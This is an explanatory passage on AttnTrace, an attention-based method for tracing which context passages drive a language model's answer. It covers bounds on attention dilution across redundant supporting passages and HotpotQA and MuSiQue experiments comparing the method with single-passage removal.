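Attention weights in a row sum to 1, so tokens with similar keys have to share. Suppose $m$ tokens in a context all support the same answer, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the largest and smallest of their query-key scores (the numbers that go into the exponential in the attention formula). AttnTrace's analysis shows that the largest weight among them is at most

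$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the scores are equal, $\Delta$ is 0 and the limit is $1/m$, so ten such tokens can get at most 0.1 each. If $\Delta$ is 1, the limit for ten tokens is 0.23.

The paper goes on to replace $\Delta$ with a bound based on how much the tokens' keys differ, which leads to this limit:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-c\sqrt{2m}}}$$

Here $c$ is larger if the query is longer or the keys are more spread out. This version supports the argument only when the keys are very similar. For $c = 0.5$, the limit falls from 0.73 with two tokens to 0.51 with ten, but then rises to 0.92 with a hundred. So the formula alone doesn't prove that each passage always gets less attention when there are more supporting passages.

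An experiment on HotpotQA gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced unrelated passages with ones that supported the same answer, keeping the context length constant. The largest attention weight on any token in the supporting passages, averaged over layers and questions, fell steadily as the number of these passages grew.

Dilution isn't necessarily an error. If any one of $m$ identical passages would be enough to produce the answer, the Shapley value splits the credit equally, giving each passage $1/m$. But dilution makes these passages harder to find among unrelated ones, whose background scores don't shrink in proportion. A supporting passage that would stand out on its own can then score close to the background.

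Removing one passage at a time does worse when evidence is redundant. On HotpotQA, with five added passages per question, this method had a precision of 0.27, compared with 0.75 for plain average attention. Average attention can therefore be better than single removals at finding a source, even though many experiments use single removals as the standard for judging attention maps.

The researchers also tested the selected passages by removing them together. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts, the added answer appeared in 77% of outputs before they deleted the five passages that the full method ranked highest, and in 1% afterward. Because this test changes the input and runs the model again, it shows whether the output depends on those passages, as well as whether the method succeeds at the task. The result supports AttnTrace's combination of averaged heads, top-scoring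 tokens and random subsets, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with maximum pooling or rollout.
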